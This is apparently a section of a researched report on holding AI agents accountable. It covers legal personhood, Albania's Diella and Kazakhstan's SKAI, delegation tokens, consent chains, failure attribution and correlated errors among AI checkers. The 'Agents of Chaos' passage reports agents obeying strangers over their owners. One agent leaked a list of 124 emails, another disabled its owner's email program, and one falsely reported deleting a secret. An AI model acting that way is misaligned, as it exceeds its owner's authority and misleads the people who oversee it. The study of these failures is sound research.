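In both systems, the companies that run the underlying models would refuse service to agents without valid credentials.

Most of these arrangements depend on people and companies to pay the deposit, run the registry and accept the duty to supervise. The scheme therefore works best for agents with identifiable owners, who could have been held accountable without it. The ship analogy has a similar weakness. Seizing a ship puts pressure on its owner because ships are expensive, but an agent built from free code may be worth nothing at auction.

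### The case for treating agents like corporations

Christian List extended his and Pettit's account of group responsibility to AI in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He tentatively argues that an AI system could be responsible and hold limited rights if it met the same conditions as a responsible corporation. He would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to act as moral agents, some arrangement transfers liability to another party, or both.

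*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI agents could form group agents, as people form corporations, with goals distinct from those of their members.

The main objection is that a corporation is made of people, who have reasons to change what it does when it is penalized. A fine reduces what shareholders own, directors can lose their jobs over a scandal, and a prosecutor can charge a manager who broke the law. An AI agent that resembles a corporation may still have nobody inside it who cares about the penalty. List's second option, transferring liability, avoids this difficulty and does not depend on whether a machine can be a moral agent.

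Limited liability protects investors from a corporation's debts. Courts and legislatures have long worked to limit its abuse, for example by making banks hold minimum capital and by letting creditors pursue the owners of a sham company. A new kind of legal person would need equivalent rules from the start.

### A legal person without money

All proposals for AI personhood face the problem that a legal person without assets can shield its owner from liability. Suppose the vendor of the drafting agent could save €5,000 a year by skipping a safety test, but skipping it would add a 1 percent yearly chance of €1 million in harm. The expected harm is €10,000 a year, so if the vendor had to pay for all of it, running the test would be cheaper.

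Now suppose the agent is the legal person and its only assets are €100,000 supplied by the vendor. The vendor can lose no more than that, so its expected loss from skipping the test is €1,000 a year, which leaves it €4,000 better off. The agent would have to hold at least €500,000 before the vendor had a financial reason to run the test. If claimants proved their case only half the time, the agent would have to hold €1 million.

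Under a similar arrangement in Roman law, an owner could give a slave a separate fund, the *peculium*, to trade with. The owner was liable only up to the value of the fund. Leibo and colleagues propose a digital version, in which agents must have registered capital or insurance. The danger is that the *peculium* protected the owner as well as the creditor. States have used separate legal persons in the same way. Governments set up the International Tin Council to steady the price of tin, and when it collapsed in 1985 with huge debts, the British courts held that its member states did not have to pay them.

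Salib and Goldstein (2024), whom Leibo and colleagues cite, give a different reason for letting agents own property. They argue that an AI system with nothing to lose has no reason to fear a sanction, and that property rights would give it something to lose. This would help a claimant only if the agent's money stays where a court can seize it, so the owner must not be free to withdraw the agent's earnings.

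### Who pays for each substitute?

Forums can use several practical substitutes for punishment. The table shows who would bear the burden of each if the benefits office or a regulator used it on the drafting agent.

| Measure | What it does | Who bears the cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Stops further harm at once | Claimants who wait longer, staff who do the work by hand, and the vendor if the office pays per file | The replacement has the same fault |
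| Loss of permissions | Lets the agent draft but not act | Staff who take over the remaining steps | Another agent acts on its behalf |
| Deposit | Compensates victims and gives the depositor a reason to take care | Whoever paid it, or customers through higher prices | The deposit is too small, or the owner withdraws it |
| Reputation record | Warns others before they rely on the agent | The vendor through lost sales, and honest newcomers with no record | The agent returns under a new identity |
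| Retraining | Tries to remove the fault | The vendor, and customers who wait | It causes new faults that nobody tests for |
| Revoked registration | Shuts the agent out of dealings with registered parties | The owner and everyone who depended on the agent | The agent moves to an unregistered market |

None of these burdens affects the agent as a fine affects a person. Suspension is the fastest remedy and often the least fair, because much of the burden falls on claimants who had no part in the mistake. An office that depends on one agent for all its files may not dare to suspend it. Leibo and colleagues compare such an agent to a bank that is "too big to fail".

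Reputation records and deposits are less effective when an operator can easily replace an agent's identity. If a new identity costs €50 and a good reputation takes a week to build, an operator will give up the old identity for almost any worthwhile gain. A range of sanctions helps. Leibo and colleagues draw on Elinor Ostrom's research into shared resources such as irrigation systems, which found that institutions tended to manage them better when their sanctions varied in severity. The office could remove one permission after a first error and reserve suspension for repeated errors, which would also spare claimants some of the delay.

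### Diella, Albania's virtual minister

Diella began in 2025 as an AI assistant on e-Albania, the state's online services portal. Pérez (2026) reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* that Albania's National Agency for Information Society built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and that the government later raised it to ministerial rank. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella would manage and award all public tenders and make them completely free of corruption. Reporter.gr noted in *Ράμα* that the government had disclosed no details of human oversight or safeguards against manipulation.

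Diella's known work is more modest. Tv Klan's *Kryeministri Rama* describes 19 services on e-Albania that citizens can obtain by voice command. *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports on a video message about procurement, in which the avatar's stated task is to "contribute" to transforming the system. Neither account mentions Diella awarding a contract.

Albania's president appoints and dismisses ministers on the prime minister's proposal. When the human minister Adea Pirdeni changed posts in October 2026, the president issued one decree to dismiss her and another to appoint her (*Adea Pirdeni emërohet në krye të Ministrisë së Administratës Publike*, 2026). For the virtual minister Diella, the presidential decree of September 2025 instead made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for creating and running it. Rama can therefore overrule or withdraw Diella,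 and parliament can question him about it. Legally, Diella is closer to a project of the prime minister's office than to a cabinet minister.

A lawsuit over Diella gives a practical answer to who is accountable. The actress Anila Bisha lent Diella her face and voice under a contract that, she says, covered only the e-Albania assistant. According to Newsit.gr's *Αγωγή στον Ράμα κάνει η ηθοποιός πίσω από την ψηφιακή «υπουργό»*, she sued the Council of Ministers, the prime minister, a private company and the state agency, but not Diella. In early 2026 a Tirana court refused to suspend Diella immediately but let the case go ahead, according to Τα Νέα's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026). Bisha is asking for €1 million.

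Rama's case for Diella was that technology has no friends and does not fear reprisals, but the people who develop and operate Diella may have friends and fear reprisals. A year after the appointment, the agency that developed Diella was under investigation over alleged bid-rigging, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The allegation shows why a system for policing tenders needs an overseer outside the agency that runs it, though it does not show that anyone tampered with Diella.

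### SKAI, a board member in Kazakhstan

Samruk-Kazyna, the fund that holds Kazakhstan's major state companies, went further and gave its system a vote. The fund's *First in the Region* (2025) presented SKAI as a "digital independent member" of the board, with access to board decisions since 2008. Its *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) describes SKAI's first meeting, which the country's prime minister chaired on 17 October 2025.

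By January 2026 SKAI had taken part in six meetings, each with three to seven items to decide. It gives an opinion on every item and votes on that basis. BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына* (2026) quotes a managing director of the fund as saying that SKAI and the other members had voted in favour of practically everything. SKAI's vote can therefore rarely have changed a result. Its opinions might still have influenced the human directors, but we can't tell from their votes alone.

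An association of minority shareholders asked Kazakhstan's financial regulator whether the appointment was legal. The regulator replied that only a natural person may sit on the board of a joint-stock company, regardless of who owns it. It added that an independent director needs professional judgement, is personally responsible, and has a fiduciary duty, meaning a legal duty to act in the company's interests. ТАСС's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* reported the reply in January 2026.

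SKAI's status since then is unclear. After the fund's sole shareholder changed the board in March 2026, Kazinform's *ەربولات دوسايەۆ «سامۇرىق-قازىنا» ديرەكتورلار كەڭەسىنەن شىعارىلدى* (2026) counted six people on it and did not name SKAI. Yet Samruk-Kazyna listed SKAI as a member in an annual report that includes a director who joined in April. The fund apparently still presents SKAI as a board member, although the regulator considers this unlawful. If SKAI ever cast the deciding vote, the losing side would have good grounds to challenge the result.

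The other directors can outvote SKAI, and the state, as sole shareholder, can remove it. SKAI's independence is doubtful because the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence owns the language model it runs on, and the head of the same government chairs the board. Nobody has taken personal responsibility for SKAI's votes the way a human director does for their own. By the regulator's reasoning, only the human directors owe the fund a director's duties.

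A corruption investigation shows that a forum has more ways to hold a human board member accountable than an AI one. In November 2026 the anti-corruption service detained Nurlan Zhakupov, the fund's chief executive and a member of its board, on suspicion of corruption, according to Trend's *Former Astana mayor Zhenis Kassymbek takes helm of Samruk-Kazyna* (2026). He may be innocent, but investigators can question him, a court can try him, and he could be imprisoned if convicted. If SKAI were under suspicion, investigators could only examine records and question the people who run it.

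### Laws against AI personhood

Some legislators want to rule out AI personhood before anyone relies on it. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons", but by 2020 it wanted the law to state that AI systems have no legal personality. In the United States, Idaho (2022) and Utah (2024) passed laws denying personhood to AI.

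More bills followed. Ohio's House Bill 469, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in September 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood, marriage, owning property, and serving as company directors or managers. It would leave responsibility for harm with people and companies. A 2025 Missouri bill, the AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act, has similar aims, and Representative Cody Maynard filed a bill against AI personhood in Oklahoma for the 2026 session.

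The ban on managing companies matters because American company law may already offer a way around a ban on AI personhood alone. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that a founder could set up a limited liability company, write an operating agreement that binds it to follow an AI system's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving a legal person with no human members. Lawyers dispute whether courts would accept this, and a law that denies personhood only to the software would not settle the question.

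The best argument for these laws is that they would prevent owners from using an AI "person" to avoid responsibility. They would help less when nobody can find an agent's owner, because declaring a human responsible does not identify that human. A ban would therefore work better alongside registration.

### Whom do people blame?

A forum's members may also have instincts about blame that differ from the law. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, asked people about imaginary crashes in cars that a human and a machine drove together. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, but when both did, they blamed the human more. This fits Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone.

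The pattern changes with the type of decision. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) used bail cases in which a person or a program made the decision or gave advice. Participants blamed people and programs about equally, but gave people more responsibility for carrying out the task and for what should happen next. They expected people and programs alike to justify their decisions. Both studies relied on hypothetical cases and predate today's agents, so they are better evidence of people's first reactions than of what a court or tribunal would decide after hearing the facts.

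In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), Lima and colleagues asked 3,559 people about electronic personhood in two studies. Participants wanted to punish automated agents that caused harm, although they did not think the agents had minds and doubted that punishment would deter them or give them what they deserved. They were also unwilling to let the agents own assets, so a court would have no assets to take from them.

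## How can authority pass through a chain of agents without losing track of who answers?

An AI agent that owns nothing cannot compensate anyone, so a person it harms must find whoever gave it authority. That search takes longer in a delegation chain, where each actor hands part of its task and authority to the next. Any handover can break the link between the harm and a person or company able to put it right.

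### One errand and three handovers

Suppose the benefits office stopped the claimant's payment because it believed she was still working abroad in April. She had left the job in March, and the appeals panel wants a letter from her former employer, with a certified translation, by Friday. She asks the AI assistant on her phone to get both for at most €200. The assistant hires a document-search firm's records agent for €140. The records agent obtains the letter and pays €60 of its fee to a third company's translation agent.

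The letter gives her last working day as 03/04. The employer writes the month first, so this means 4 March, but the translation agent writes 3 April. The panel upholds the stop, and the claimant loses €2,400.

Each handover should have fixed six things in advance.

| | Claimant to assistant | Assistant to records agent | Records agent to translation agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The claimant, the assistant and its provider | The same, plus the records agent and its firm | The same, plus the translation agent and its company |
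| Scope | Obtain, translate and submit one letter | Obtain one letter and have it translated | Translate that letter |
| Spending limit | €200 in total | €140, including its own fee | A fee of €60 and no other spending |
| Expiry | Friday, 5 pm | Thursday, 5 pm | Thursday, noon |
| Right to delegate | Yes, to registered firms | Yes, for the translation only | No |
| Who can withdraw permission | The claimant | The claimant or the assistant | The claimant, the assistant or the records agent |

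From left to right, the permissions shrink and more parties can cancel them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), by three Google DeepMind researchers, proposes making this narrowing a rule, so that an agent delegating part of a task may pass on only the permissions that part requires. It also proposes that some agents should need an outside check before they delegate at all, because an agent that can do a job may not be able to judge who else can.

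The spending limit must cover the whole errand. If the assistant makes two purchases of €150 at the same time, each may pass a check against €200. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that prevents this by reserving the money against a total limit before issuing a single-use permission. But a spending limit does not limit the possible harm. The claimant lost twelve times what she had allowed the assistant to spend.

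### Do agents obey the people they work for?

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that the claimant could enforce these limits just by writing them into the assistant's instructions. Its six agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal AI assistants. Each agent had an owner, its own virtual machine, an email account and access to a group chat, and could change its own instruction files. For two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with the agents, often as strangers with no authority over them, and tried to make them fail.

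The agents carried out most requests from people who did not own them, unless the requests looked openly harmful. One gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with that person. The same agent disabled its owner's email program to protect another stranger's secret, then reported that it had deleted the secret, although the message was still in the mailbox.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that agents do not reliably behave as if they were accountable to their owners. The agents tended to satisfy whoever had spoken most recently, urgently or forcefully. In the email case, Shapira and colleagues don't choose between at least five parties who could be blamed: the stranger who asked, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers who gave the agent such wide powers, and the company that trained the model.

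The agents also had some successes. Two of them rejected a message from a researcher who claimed to be their owner and to have lost control of his accounts. They confirmed their suspicion by messaging the owner's usual chat account, a check that would have been useless if someone really had stolen that account.

These are case studies of early software, using models that have since been replaced. They show that such failures happen, but not how often. A better model would probably refuse more of the strangers' requests, but it would still receive its owner's instructions and a stranger's message as the same kind of text, so it would have no sure way to tell which of them carries authority. Enforcing the limits outside the agent is safer. A bank can then refuse to pay more than €200, whatever someone has persuaded the assistant to do.

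### Passing on a permission

The OAuth standard lets one app read a user's calendar in another without the user's password. The app instead receives a token, a digital pass with limited permissions. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues extended OAuth and a related login standard to AI agents. One token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token links the two and states what the user has allowed. The bank can then see that a request comes from the assistant acting for the claimant, not from the claimant herself.

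This works well for the first handover. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) objects that an OAuth extension of this kind transfers authority securely but does not cover agents that delegate in turn. The records agent could use an existing procedure, token exchange, to swap its token for one that the translation agent can use. The standard provides a way for the new token to list the parties that acted earlier, as *Bounded Agents* (2026) explains, so *AIP* (2026) goes too far in claiming that the token keeps no record of the chain. But this list does not reduce anyone's authority, and token exchange does not itself compute a narrower permission for each new agent.

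Another kind of token, the macaroon, lets whoever holds it add restrictions that the next holder cannot remove. It relies on a function *f* that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose the bank issues a pass for the errand and seals it with a secret number:

- The bank computes seal 1 = *f*(secret, "spend on this errand") and gives it to the assistant.
- The assistant computes seal 2 = *f*(seal 1, "at most €140") and passes on only seal 2.
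- The records agent computes seal 3 = *f*(seal 2, "at most €60, until Thursday noon") and passes on only seal 3.

The translation agent cannot work backwards from seal 3 to seal 2, so it cannot drop the €60 limit. The bank knows the secret, so it can check the pass by repeating the whole calculation. Anyone else checking it needs the secret too. This is why *AIP* recommends macaroons for simple cases where all the checkers belong to one trusted system, but considers them insufficient between firms.

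In April 2026, *AI Identity* (2026) found no production-ready standard that lets every server along a chain trace an agent's authority back to the person who started it. A draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, was still at an early stage. Payment companies have moved faster because they need proof that a customer approved a purchase. According to *Provable Authority*, Google's protocol uses a signed mandate tied to the contents of the transaction, and Visa's protocol lets merchants verify an agent.

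The American standards agency NIST took up the problem in February 2026 with a draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). NIST (2026) asked for comments on how to identify, authorise and audit agents, and how to prevent anyone from later denying what an agent did. It also launched a wider AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February (National Law Review, *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). The draft drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a November talk on NIST's next steps. Until a common standard exists, the three companies in the claimant's chain would have to agree on their own arrangements.

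### Withdrawing it

Suppose the claimant finds an official translation on Wednesday and cancels the errand. The assistant stops, but the translation agent may keep working. *ResidualAuth* (2026) notes that the token-exchange standard does not require a lasting link between a token and the new one issued in exchange for it, so whether a cancellation reaches agents further down the chain depends on how each company built its system.

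One remedy is for every server to check with the issuer that a token is still valid each time it is used. This is slow, and work stops if the issuer is offline. Short expiry times are simpler. If tokens last fifteen minutes and the issuer renews them only while the errand is active, the translation agent can continue for at most fifteen minutes after the claimant cancels.

An agent may also hold permission by more than one route. Suppose the claimant's housing adviser has separately hired the same translation agent to work on her file. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that represents each permission as a link in a network. An agent keeps its access after someone cancels one link if another independent route remains valid. That protects the adviser's work, but the claimant may think she has shut the agent out when she has not. She should see a list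 of the remaining routes whenever she cancels one.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose that software cancel tokens throughout a chain when an agent behaves suspiciously or its reputation suddenly drops. Neither kind of cancellation can undo what has already happened, so the translation company will still have read the letter and may have kept a copy.

### When consent gets lost

Even if every handover has a valid token, the person may never have agreed to the final action. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026) examines how consent becomes less specific and less valid as robots delegate to other robots. In one example, a resident tells a household system to keep the house tidy. The system assigns the kitchen to a cleaning robot, which has a delivery robot throw out expired items. Each robot interprets its instruction reasonably, but the resident may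 not have agreed to throw anything away.

Haklidir lists four reasons why this happens. Some physical actions cannot be undone. People change their minds after consenting but before the robot acts. The conditions they attached to their consent do not reach robots further down the chain. And vague words become vaguer each time another robot interprets them. Haklidir proposes that, by default, nobody may pass consent on unless the person who gave it has explicitly allowed it.

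Haklidir also proposes measuring how far a chain has strayed from the original consent as the share of the last agent's permissions that the consent doesn't cover. Suppose the translation company's terms let its agent read the letter, translate it, store it and use it as training data. If the claimant agreed only to reading and translation, two of the four permissions fall outside the consent, and the measure is 0.5.

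A separate score decides when a robot must ask again. In a hospital example, a patient agrees to "daily care assistance" from a robot nurse. The nurse delegates medicine delivery to a pharmacy robot, which delegates giving the medicine to a bedside robot. The score combines four numbers between 0 and 1, with the greatest weight on how hard the action is to undo:

0.4 × 0.6 (irreversibility) + 0.2 × 0.375 (delay) + 0.2 × 0.6 (length of chain) + 0.2 × 0.3 (vagueness) = 0.495

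This exceeds the example's threshold of 0.45, so the bedside robot must ask the patient. But the three-hour delay contributes 0.075. If the robot had acted at once, the score would have been 0.42, and under the score alone it could have given the medicine without asking, although the patient had never mentioned medicine. Haklidir's design also checks actions against a list of what the person has authorised, and in this case that list protects the patient better than the score does. Haklidir accepts that the weights and the threshold still need testing.

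Haklidir reviewed four EU laws, including the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation, and found that none deals with consent passing from one agent to another.

### Accept full liability or stop

The claimant has a contract with the provider of her assistant, but none with the other two companies. Tomašev and colleagues would let responsibility follow the contracts. Each company would answer for the whole task it accepted and could not avoid responsibility by blaming a subcontractor. She would claim from the provider, the provider from the document-search firm, and that firm from the translation company.

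In a long chain, this can still leave her without an effective claim. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose "liability firebreaks" at set points in the chain. An agent that reaches one must either accept full liability for everything downstream or stop and ask the human principal for renewed authority.

Suppose there is a firebreak where the assistant hires the records agent, and the assistant accepts liability. Its provider must then pay the claimant €2,400, whoever made the mistake. If the other two companies' contracts limit their liability to their fees, the loss is distributed as follows.

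| Company | Pays out | Recovers | Bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's provider | €2,400 | €140 | €2,260 |
| Document-search firm | €140 | €60 | €80 |
| Translation company | €60 | €0 | €60 |

The claimant loses nothing, but the company whose agent misread the date bears only a fortieth of the loss. It has little financial reason to improve unless the provider demands better terms or stops doing business with it. Without the firebreak, the provider might limit its own liability to its fee, say €10, and the claimant would bear the remaining €2,390. (Whether a court would enforce such limits is a question of liability law.)

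Accepting liability also costs the provider money. If one errand in fifty ends in a loss like this one, the provider pays about €45 per errand on average, more than four times its fee. It will then either charge more or stop and ask.

If the assistant stops, it should tell the claimant who would do the translation, what she could lose if there is a mistake, and how little the company would pay. She could then choose an insured translator. But if the assistant shows her only a button marked "continue", she will probably press it and bear the risk again. Stopping may also make her miss the deadline if the question arrives on Thursday night while she is asleep.

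Tomašev and colleagues recognise that people who receive too many requests start to approve them without thinking. They want interruptions to depend on stakes and uncertainty, with stricter firebreaks for irreversible actions. In this errand, the best place for a firebreak is just before the assistant submits the translation, because until then anyone who notices the wrong month can correct it.

A promise to accept liability is worth only what the party making it can pay. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an agent should deposit money before it starts, and get it back unless the customer objects within a set period and deposits a matching sum. This might suit two companies that trade with each other, but a claimant whose income has stopped may have no money to deposit, and may learn of the mistake only when the panel rules against her. If the period has ended by then, she receives nothing,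 although the agent's reputation suffers.

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, starts from a different principle, that no agent can promise anything on behalf of another. Whoever receives a result is free to refuse it and so is responsible for accepting it. The records agent could not excuse itself by saying it had merely passed on the translation. An agent's owner has ultimate responsibility for the agent, while the end user has final responsibility for choosing to use the chain. The last point is too hard on the claimant, because people can refuse only the mistakes they can see, and she saw less of the chain than any of the companies did.

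### Can anyone tell which agent failed?

The provider that has paid €2,400 will want to know whose mistake it was. In 2025, Shaokun Zhang and colleagues introduced the Who&When benchmark, which tests whether a language model can work this out from records of 184 tasks at which groups of AI agents failed. For each record, the model names the agent responsible and the decisive step. The best methods named the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases but the right step in only 14.2 percent.

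*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains why the agent responsible for a failure is easier to identify than the step. An agent usually takes several steps, so a model can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent. With three agents and thirty steps, a random guess finds the agent one time in three and the step one time in thirty.

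The 2026 paper *AUDITA* compared three ways of questioning one open model, Qwen2.5-72B, on the same 184 cases. One method scored highest on agents, at 51.1 percent, and another scored highest on steps, at 33.7 percent. The model dates from 2024, so a current one might do better.

Other researchers have changed the test. *ReCast* (2026) uses a successor called Who&When Pro, which contains 12,326 failed runs. Its designers planted an error in a run that had succeeded and kept the case only if the error made it fail, so they know one true cause of each failure, though real failures may have several. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also counts an answer as correct if the chosen step is within a set number of steps of the decisive one.

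*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) goes further and argues that a failure often has several defensible explanations. It asked models the same questions repeatedly and compared their varied answers with a range of human expert judgements. The models did well on this test, although they were nearly random at finding single steps on Who&When. Some of the gain comes from accepting more answers, but the claimant's case suggests that the broader test is also more realistic, because more than one agent contributed to the failure. The translation agent misread the date, the records agent failed to compare it with other documents, and the assistant submitted the translation without showing it to her.

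### A complete log and a cause

All these tests start from a log, and even a perfect log leaves out much of what an investigator needs. It can show that the translation agent wrote "3 April" at 2:05 pm, but not whether the panel would have decided differently had the agent written "4 March", or whether the records agent should have checked. Solozobov similarly says that a log may hold enough information to repeat a decision exactly but not enough to judge whether the system had the right data or was suitable for the task.

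*AUDITA* tries to supply both a trustworthy log and an explanation of cause. Each agent signs its messages, cites the earlier messages on which it acted, and states what effect it intends. At regular intervals, software computes a short fingerprint of the latest batch of messages and links it to the previous one. All the parties hold the fingerprints. If a company changes one word of an old message, the fingerprint no longer matches. When something goes wrong, the analysis has five steps:

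1. It starts from the harm and follows the citations backwards.
2. It removes messages whose effects never reached the outcome, such as a draft translation that nobody used.
3. It gives each remaining party a degree of responsibility using Chockler and Halpern's measure. If two mistakes would each have been enough to lose the appeal, each party has a degree of 1/2.
4. It runs the events again without each suspected cause, and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls.
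5. It checks whether the party broke a duty that someone had registered in advance. It finds a party culpable only if the party both broke a duty and was a cause.

Failing to act can also count as a cause. If the records agent had a duty to check dates against the claimant's payslips and did not, it shares responsibility with the translation agent.

In one experiment, researchers introduced faults while a team of AI agents solved school mathematics problems. The researchers measured how far the degrees of responsibility each method assigned were from the true ones, with 0 as a perfect score.

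| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Language model that names one culprit | 0.589 |
| Removing one suspected cause at a time | 0.408 |
| Dividing responsibility by a formula from game theory (Shapley values) | 0.223 |
| *AUDITA*, knowing the correct answers to the problems | 0.170 |
| *AUDITA*, without the answers | 0.159 |

The comparison favours *AUDITA*, because the researchers defined true responsibility by the same rules their method applies. The language model could name only one responsible party, but 138 of the 145 harmful cases had at least two. *AUDITA*'s advantage over the game-theory formula was small, and it reversed when the agents ran on the smallest model.

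A more informative test used simulated accidents in which nobody was at fault. *AUDITA* blamed no one in any of the 300 cases. Language models blamed someone every time, even though "none" was an allowed answer. A company that lets a language model investigate its accidents may therefore blame someone who was not at fault.

*AUDITA* has been tested only in simulations, and the full method requires rerunning the events. On the 184 Who&When cases, which nobody can rerun, a reduced version identified the right agent 40.8 percent of the time, slightly less often than the ordinary methods. In the claimant's chain, three companies would have to preserve the exact versions of their agents and cooperate in a rerun. If they use commercial models over the internet, the rerun will not be exact, so the best available answer is a probability.

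The paper also proves that no test based only on the record and the registered duties can both clear everyone who followed the rules and catch everyone whose wrong output caused harm. Better engineering cannot remove this limit. Suppose the translation agent followed every rule and still misread the date. *AUDITA* would report that the agent was a cause but not culpable. The claimant would then depend on a rule like the firebreak, which makes someone pay without requiring proof of fault.

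### Who holds the records?

A record detailed enough to trace the mistake would contain the claimant's employment history and show each company its competitors' suppliers. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the records agent could check the translation agent's work and send the assistant a signed summary. The assistant then has to trust the records agent to check properly, perhaps because an outside body has certified it. They also mention zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a program ran correctly without revealing its data. Such a proof could show that the translation program ran as designed, but the program might still have misread the date.

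These protections take money and time. Tomašev and colleagues warn that poorer users could be left to rely on agents that nobody has checked. They propose a minimum level of reliability for everyone and compulsory checks for sensitive tasks, such as those involving money or health data.

A central registry of agents would make it easier to find the company behind each one. It would also give the registrar great power, since a company whose agent loses its registration may lose its customers the same day. The registrar could favour some companies over others, or collect a history of the tasks people give their agents. It would need to give reasons for removing an agent and let companies appeal to someone else. Tomašev and colleagues reject central registries because they doubt that registries could cope with the number of agents. They prefer competing markets in which agents carry signed references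 from earlier customers. But one operator could create many false identities that vouch for one another, so somebody would still have to decide whose references count.

Without shared records, the translation company would hold the log of its own mistake. It could alter the entry, lose it, or release only the parts that favored it. *AUDITA* tested what signatures and fingerprints add. Forged entries framed an innocent party in all 450 attempts on an unsigned copy of the record, but did not change the verdict on the signed version. Deleted messages made the verdict less precise, but the system flagged each deletion and named the author of the missing message.

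Signatures do not help with what companies never record. When the researchers moved 31 percent of the agents' coordination off the record, some of the responsibility could no longer be traced. If the document-search firm and the translation company agree on a date format by phone, no fingerprint will show that agreement. The claimant's assistant should at least keep its own copy of every signed message it receives, so that the claimant does not have to ask the company she is accusing for the evidence.

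## Do several checkers, human or AI, really check one another?

A signed log can prove that the checking agent and the caseworker both approved stopping a payment, but not that the second approval protected the claimant. If both reviewers tend to overlook the same things, she is hardly safer with two than with one. Mistakes that checkers tend to make on the same cases are called correlated errors. An office can easily miss them because two reviewers who make the same mistake seem to confirm each other.

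### The jury theorem and its condition

The mathematical case for several checkers comes from the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. When a group decides a yes-or-no question by majority vote, its accuracy rises toward 100 percent as the group grows, provided that each member has the same better-than-even chance of being right and the members err independently.

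Suppose three reviewers at the benefits office each judge 80 percent of files correctly. All three are right on 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2 percent of files, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 38.4 percent, so the majority is right on 89.6 percent. Voting makes things worse if each reviewer is right on only 40 percent of files, because the majority is then right on 35.2 percent.

Independence means that one reviewer's mistake on a file does not make another reviewer's mistake on it any more likely. If the three always err on the same files, their majority is right on 80 percent, exactly like one reviewer. Between these extremes, a formula gives the chance that two checkers both miss an error, if each alone misses a proportion *p* of errors:

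*p*² + *r* *p*(1 − *p*)

Here *r* is the correlation between the checkers' misses. It ranges from 0 for independent checkers to 1 for checkers who always miss the same errors. The formula rearranges the standard definition of correlation, which *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) applies to AI agents. If each checker misses 10 percent of errors, 1 percent get past both at *r* = 0, 5.5 percent at *r* = 0.5 and 10 percent at *r* = 1.

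Measurements in *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) fit the formula. Two automated triage programs, which used older machine-learning methods rather than language models, were each wrong in nearly 20 percent of 82,332 cases. Both were wrong in 13.4 percent of cases, compared with the 3.8 percent expected if their errors had been independent. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.61 between their errors.

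Under a related formula, *n* checkers with correlation *r* supply as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) point out in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that at *r* = 0.5, no number of checkers is worth more than two independent ones. They trace the problem to software engineering. Knight and Leveson compared 27 versions of a program that different people had written separately from one specification, and found that the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Later theory explained that some inputs are harder than others, so programs can fail on the same inputs without sharing any code. AI agents have a further reason to fail together, because they often share a model.

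### How often do language models make the same mistakes?

Researchers usually measure whether checkers make the same mistakes by using questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public collections of multiple-choice results, one with 71 models on 14,042 questions and another with 349 models on 12,032. It compared pairs of models only on questions both got wrong, because two good models will agree on most questions by both being right. In the smaller group of models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen wrong answers at random. In the larger group, where questions had more options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they had different developers and architectures.

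Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend across 130 models, using a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They also had models mark other models' answers. A large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67 percent of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51 percent against 41 percent). All nine judges in the study favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. A checking agent that resembles the drafting agent will probably be lenient in the same way.

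Newer models still tend to make mistakes on the same questions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs from the RewardBench benchmark. The three judges were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Together they supplied as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

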